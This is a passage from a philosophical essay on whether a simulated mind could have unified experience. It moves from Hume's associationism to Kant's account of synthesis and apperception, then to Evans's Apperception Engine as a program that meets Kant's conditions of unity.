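If Hume is right, a simulated mind's thoughts would need only the kinds of relation that hold between ours. The program could supply these as long as the woman had thoughts to relate. Hume's account doesn't extend to Egan's dust, even though he also thought that we observe nothing in causation beyond regular patterns. He required a cause to come before its effect and to be next to it, and scattered dust meets neither condition. But Hume was dissatisfied with his own account, and he confessed in an appendix to the *Treatise* that he couldn't explain what unites our successive perceptions in one consciousness.

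Immanuel Kant thought association couldn't be the whole explanation, because it depends on an order that is already there. If cinnabar, a red mineral, were sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes heavy and sometimes light, nobody would learn to think of its weight on seeing its colour. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that a person experiences a world only by following rules to combine what the senses provide into objects that last and change, and that she must also be able to think of all these perceptions as her own.

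Kant's example of a house and a ship shows what the rules add. Someone looking at a house can start with the roof or the cellar, but someone watching a ship drift downstream has to see it upstream first. We treat this fixed order as belonging to the ship. In the simulated kitchen, the woman can look at the cup and the bin in either order, but she has to see the cup at place 3 before place 4. A mind that couldn't tell these two kinds of order apart would have a series of perceptions but no experience of anything moving.

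Kant didn't think this unity proved that a single substance lay beneath it. He imagined a series of substances, each passing on all its states to the next, as one ball passes on its motion when it strikes another. The last substance would be aware of all the earlier states as its own. If that is possible, it shouldn't matter that a computer keeps moving the woman's states from one part of its memory to another.

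Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, turned Kant's account into a working program that receives a series of unlabelled sensor readings. Following Kant, he requires the program to interpret the readings as signs of an external world, with objects that persist while their properties change according to general laws. Evans thinks that predicting the next reading isn't enough. Given the cup's places in the table (2, 3, 4, 5 and 5), the program would need a theory such as "there is an object that moves one place at each step until something stops it".

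The theory must also meet several conditions of unity. One is that relations between pairs of things must connect all of Kant's "intuitions", which are representations of particular objects or of their properties at a particular time. A list of facts about a cup, a head and a bin would fail this condition if nothing related them. Evans reports that the conditions exclude so many alternatives that the engine can find human-readable theories from very little data.

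So a program can meet formal conditions like those Kant set for a unified experience, at least on Evans's reading of him. This makes it harder to argue that nothing in a computer could connect one state coherently with another. It doesn't show that there is anything it is like to be the Apperception Engine, since a program could find a good theory of its sensor readings without feeling anything. It also doesn't show that the objects in the theory exist, since a unified theory can still be false. Evans points out that experience in Kant's sense can misrepresent the world.

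Kant's interpreters also disagree about whether an intuition relates the mind to a real external object or is only a representation that might occur without one. Evans takes it to be a representation, partly because he can write a program that has representations but finds it entirely unclear how anyone could begin to program a direct relation to an external thing. O'Malley would agree that this is difficult, but he thinks human cognition begins with such a relation.
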